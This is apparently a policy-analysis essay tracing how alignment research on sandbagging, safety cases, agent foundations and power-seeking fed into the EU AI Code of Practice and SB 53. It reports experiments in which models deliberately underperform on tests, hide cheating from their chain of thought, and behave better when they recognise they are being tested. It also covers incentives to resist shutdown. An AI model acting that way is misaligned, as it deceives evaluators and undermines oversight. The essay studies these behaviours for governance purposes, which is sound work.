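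The team then trained smaller models to hide dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. The training used artificial questions, but the models also hid this knowledge on an established benchmark not used in training. A tester without the password would have seen a fairly harmless model.

Models could also aim for a particular score, which makes sandbagging harder to spot. Guessing on a test with four options per question gets about 25% right, so a model that scores 5% must know the answers it is avoiding. A model that knows nearly everything but aims for 45% looks mediocre. The researchers had less success training a model to copy the answers that a specific weaker model would give.

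These experiments showed that models could sandbag when someone told or trained them to, but not that they would do so otherwise. In December 2024, Apollo Research tested whether they would. It gave models an arithmetic test and documents saying that a score above 50% would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 all scored lower than they did without that threat. Nobody had told them to underperform, though in the main version Apollo had given them a goal that required mathematics.

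Other researchers looked for countermeasures. In May 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues showed that a few good demonstrations of a task were often enough to train a password-locked model to reveal its full ability. They warned that this method might fail once a model's hidden abilities exceeded those of the people writing the demonstrations.

In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a game to test whether sandbagging could be detected. One team trained a set of models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in scores didn't prove that a model had sandbagged. A developer could still use this training to measure what a model can do,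 without knowing whether it had sandbagged.

Anthropic's researchers published their own sandbagging test in October 2024 and ran it on two Claude models. Nine months later, the Code made addressing sandbagging a duty. Samwald and colleagues suggest several techniques in Appendix 3.2, including fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow task). This is consistent with Greenblatt and Roger's result, although the drafters may have got the idea elsewhere.

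The duty refers to the state of the art, so the institute's game may have changed what the duty requires. A signatory that only asks its model to try harder would now struggle to defend that method, since the institute found such prompting unreliable. Outsiders can't easily check what signatories do, because the detailed reports go to the AI Office and companies have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. There is no public evidence that a developer has added or changed a test because of Appendix 3.2.

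### Safety cases

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted them. In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed them for advanced AI. They described several kinds of argument a developer could make, including that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe or that the controls around it would prevent one. In October, Marie Buhl and colleagues argued more broadly for using safety cases in AI. The AI Security Institute started a research programme on them the same year and has since published templates, including one for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks.

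Anthropic and Google DeepMind both included safety cases in their frameworks. Anthropic had promised that once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, it would write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. GovAI points out that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework dropped this promise along with the pause pledge. Anthropic still says developers should produce a "strong argument" at a higher threshold, but now presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry.

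The Code's Measure 7.2 requires something close to a safety case, though it doesn't use that term. So after Anthropic dropped its affirmative case in 2026, it still had to give the AI Office a similar argument for any new systemic-risk model it offered in the EU.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. In most proposed safety cases for AI, the argument is that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing seriously wrong with it.

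Feakins and colleagues also criticize the arguments themselves. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on test results, with no reasoning to connect the two. A reader would need to know, for example, why a model that fails a set of hacking exercises couldn't help a skilled criminal. Without such reasoning, safety cases can become "paper safety", documents that a company produces to confirm a decision it has already made.

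Another of their examples shows that a mistake can spread as easily as a good idea. One influential proposal recommended reviewing a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside each safety case. The *International AI Safety Report* then cited the recommendation. But the inventors of risk cases had meant them to replace safety cases, and the UK Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected them. Officials who relied on the report would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

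The critique is strongest on timing, because a developer that waits until a model is finished can't easily undo a bad decision about how to train it. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because an engineer usually knows which part of a design prevents which failure, while AI developers often can't say which training decision produced a particular behaviour. A safety case covering a model's whole development would therefore contain more guesswork than one for an engine.

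In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. Developers would then have to make the safety case while they can still change the model, which is part of what Feakins and colleagues want. But competitors could ignore the statement unless a law imposed the same requirement.

### Agent foundations and safety guarantees

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, such as how a perfectly rational machine would choose between actions or whether it would let people switch it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a set of goals that would make an agent accept being shut down. A simple version of the problem shows why this is hard. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its work:

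- If it gets 4 points for being shut down, it has a reason to disable the off switch.
- If it gets 12 points, it has a reason to press the switch itself.
- If it gets exactly 10 points, it doesn't mind either way, so it has no reason to spend any effort repairing the switch if it breaks.

None of the proposals in the paper solved the whole problem. Even a solution would be hard to turn into a rule, because a language model has no written list of points for an inspector to read. No frontier developer is known to have built a model on a result from agent foundations, and no regulator has required one to.

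Work on quantitative safety guarantees aims at something more practical. Testing alone can't show that a model is extremely reliable. If a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failures, it can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate *p* is below about 0.3%, the value at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

At 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 30,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

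In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a different approach that combines a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets that standard. The verifier would produce a proof, or a proven limit on the probability of harm. For a system that controls valves in a chemical plant, engineers could describe the plant's physics and set a maximum pressure. For a chatbot, they would have to describe people's beliefs and define manipulation precisely enough for a proof.

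The Code mentions such guarantees in Measure 5.1, but only as an example of a safety mitigation, so a signatory can leave them out if its other measures are appropriate. The Code probably doesn't require them because nobody knew how to produce one for a large language model, and the duty would have been impossible to meet. Lack of access to the drafters doesn't explain the omission, since Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, chaired one of the working groups that wrote the Code.

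| Line of research | First developer known to adopt it | First outside requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | Anthropic, September 2023 | The Code, July 2025 |
| Deception in tests | Anthropic, October 2024 | The Code, July 2025 |
| Safety cases | Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in their frameworks | The Code, July 2025, though not by name |
| Agent foundations | None | None |
| Quantitative guarantees | None for a frontier model | None |

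### Duties, examples and risk sources in the Code

Several other terms from alignment research appear in the Code, but a term's presence doesn't mean that developers have to act on it.

| Term | Where it appears | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in evaluations, such as sandbagging | Appendix 3.2 | Duty to minimise the risk |
| Model organisms | Measure 3.2 | Example of an evaluation method |
| Unfaithful chains of thought | Measure 5.1 | Example of a problem that filtering training data might prevent |
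| Quantitative safety guarantees | Measure 5.1 | Example of a mitigation |
| Defences against a model that subverts its own safeguards | Measure 5.1 | Example of an emerging mitigation |
| Power-seeking | Appendices 1.3.2 and 1.4 | Listed source of risk |

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It is unfaithful when it doesn't reflect how the model reached that answer, for instance when a model copies a leaked solution and then writes out a calculation as if it had solved the problem itself. A signatory doesn't have to filter its training data to prevent unfaithful reasoning, and it can evaluate a model without building a model organism.

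Every signatory to the Code must assess the risk of losing control of its model. The Code lists power-seeking as a possible source of that risk, which carries more force than mentioning it as an example. A developer that ignored power-seeking would have a weak assessment, though it could choose how to investigate it.

Theory has also had some influence in the case of power-seeking. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in certain simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals keeps options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Work of this kind helped make power-seeking a standard concern among researchers, though the proof doesn't show developers how to test a language model for it. By 2025 power-seeking was on the Code's list of risks.

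### Does the law only copy what companies already do?

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on this question in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the reports published with new models, for statements matching the 16 safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft. They found relevant quotations from at least five companies for most of the measures under those commitments.

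This supports the view that the Code copied existing practice. Developers have said much the same about American law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

But the mapping is also consistent with the opposite view, that the law spreads some companies' practices to the rest. If the researchers examined 13 companies and found relevant quotations from five, the other eight may have published nothing on that measure. A relevant quotation also doesn't show that a company does everything in the measure, or that the company follows its own document. Stelling and colleagues say the mapping doesn't indicate legal compliance. Some of the documents also date from after Seoul, so outside pressure may have produced part of the "voluntary" practice.

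The Code also requires things that most companies had not promised, such as open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour (Measure 3.2). When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks in a separate study, most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The frameworks mostly covered familiar dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so the Code can't have copied this requirement from normal industry practice.

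The case for the second view is even stronger when a company wants to stop doing something. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic argued SB 53 ensures transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

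SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it does so openly. The Code is stricter. Every update to a framework needs a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and the new version must still be state of the art. Measure 4.2 also allows a signatory to continue developing a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a similar pledge to pause, but it remained a signatory, so the duty in the Code still applied to it. That duty is limited, though, because each signatory sets its own risk tiers.

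Lawmakers took most of the content of the framework requirements from companies, so the law matters mainly for developers that never had a good framework or later want a weaker one. They copied less from companies in the rules on deception in tests. Anthropic had published a test for sandbagging, but the duty to use state-of-the-art techniques against it went beyond what the industry had generally accepted.

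### Why measurable results travel further

A research result gets closer to becoming a requirement when someone without the researcher's expertise, or at least someone outside the company, can tell whether a developer has acted on it. An official can check whether a company has a safety framework by asking for the document. Checking for sandbagging takes more work, but a tester can train the model on a few demonstrations and see whether its score rises. No comparable check exists for whether a model would keep its own off switch working under all circumstances.

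The same pattern appears within each line of research. Lawmakers readily required developers to publish a framework, but left them to decide how much risk is too much, which is harder to check. The Code requires developers to justify a model's safety in writing, but has no rule for deciding whether the reasoning is good enough.

The timing is also consistent with this explanation. The sandbagging experiments appeared in June 2024, and the Code followed 13 months later, in July 2025. Agent foundations researchers had published an agenda by 2014, but it still hasn't led to a requirement. Measurability probably isn't the only cause, since sandbagging also threatens the tests that regulators were planning to rely on, which gave them another reason to care about it.

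Theory can still influence requirements if experimenters turn it into something measurable. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and under observation, then changes once it is strong enough to get its way. At the time, nobody could test this on a real system. Ten years later, researchers could measure a small part of it by checking whether a model hid its abilities in a test. A count of only the papers that led directly to a rule would leave out Bostrom's contribution.

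### When developers train for the test

Once a rule depends on a test, a developer has a reason to improve the score by whatever means is easiest. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 versions of a model sandbag, and a test catches eight of them without false alarms. If the company discards those eight, it keeps 92, of which two, or about 2%, sandbag.

Now suppose the company retrains the eight failures until they pass. Four become honest and four learn to sandbag in a way the test can't detect. All 100 versions then pass, but six sandbag. The measured rate of sandbagging is zero, while the true rate is almost three times what it would have been if the company had discarded the failures.

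In March 2025 OpenAI reported that when it penalised a model for writing in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat on coding tasks, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, one of the models, o3, went from a 13% rate of covert actions to 0.4%. But the models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that this explained part of the improvement.

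Companies can also respond to a test rather than to the danger it is meant to measure. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. GovAI reports that Anthropic changed the policy partly because it gave the company an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached.

The Code's drafters anticipated some of this. Signatories must describe the limitations of their safeguards to the AI Office, and Measure 7.3 gives as one example that training on bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. The glossary also lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show that an evaluation is valid.

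If evaluators keep some of their tests secret, developers can't train for them as easily, but other researchers can't reproduce the results. As a compromise, the Code lets a developer show that an evaluation is reproducible by giving the data and code securely to the AI Office. The Office would need staff who can rerun the evaluation and replace the secret tests whenever one leaks into a model's training data.
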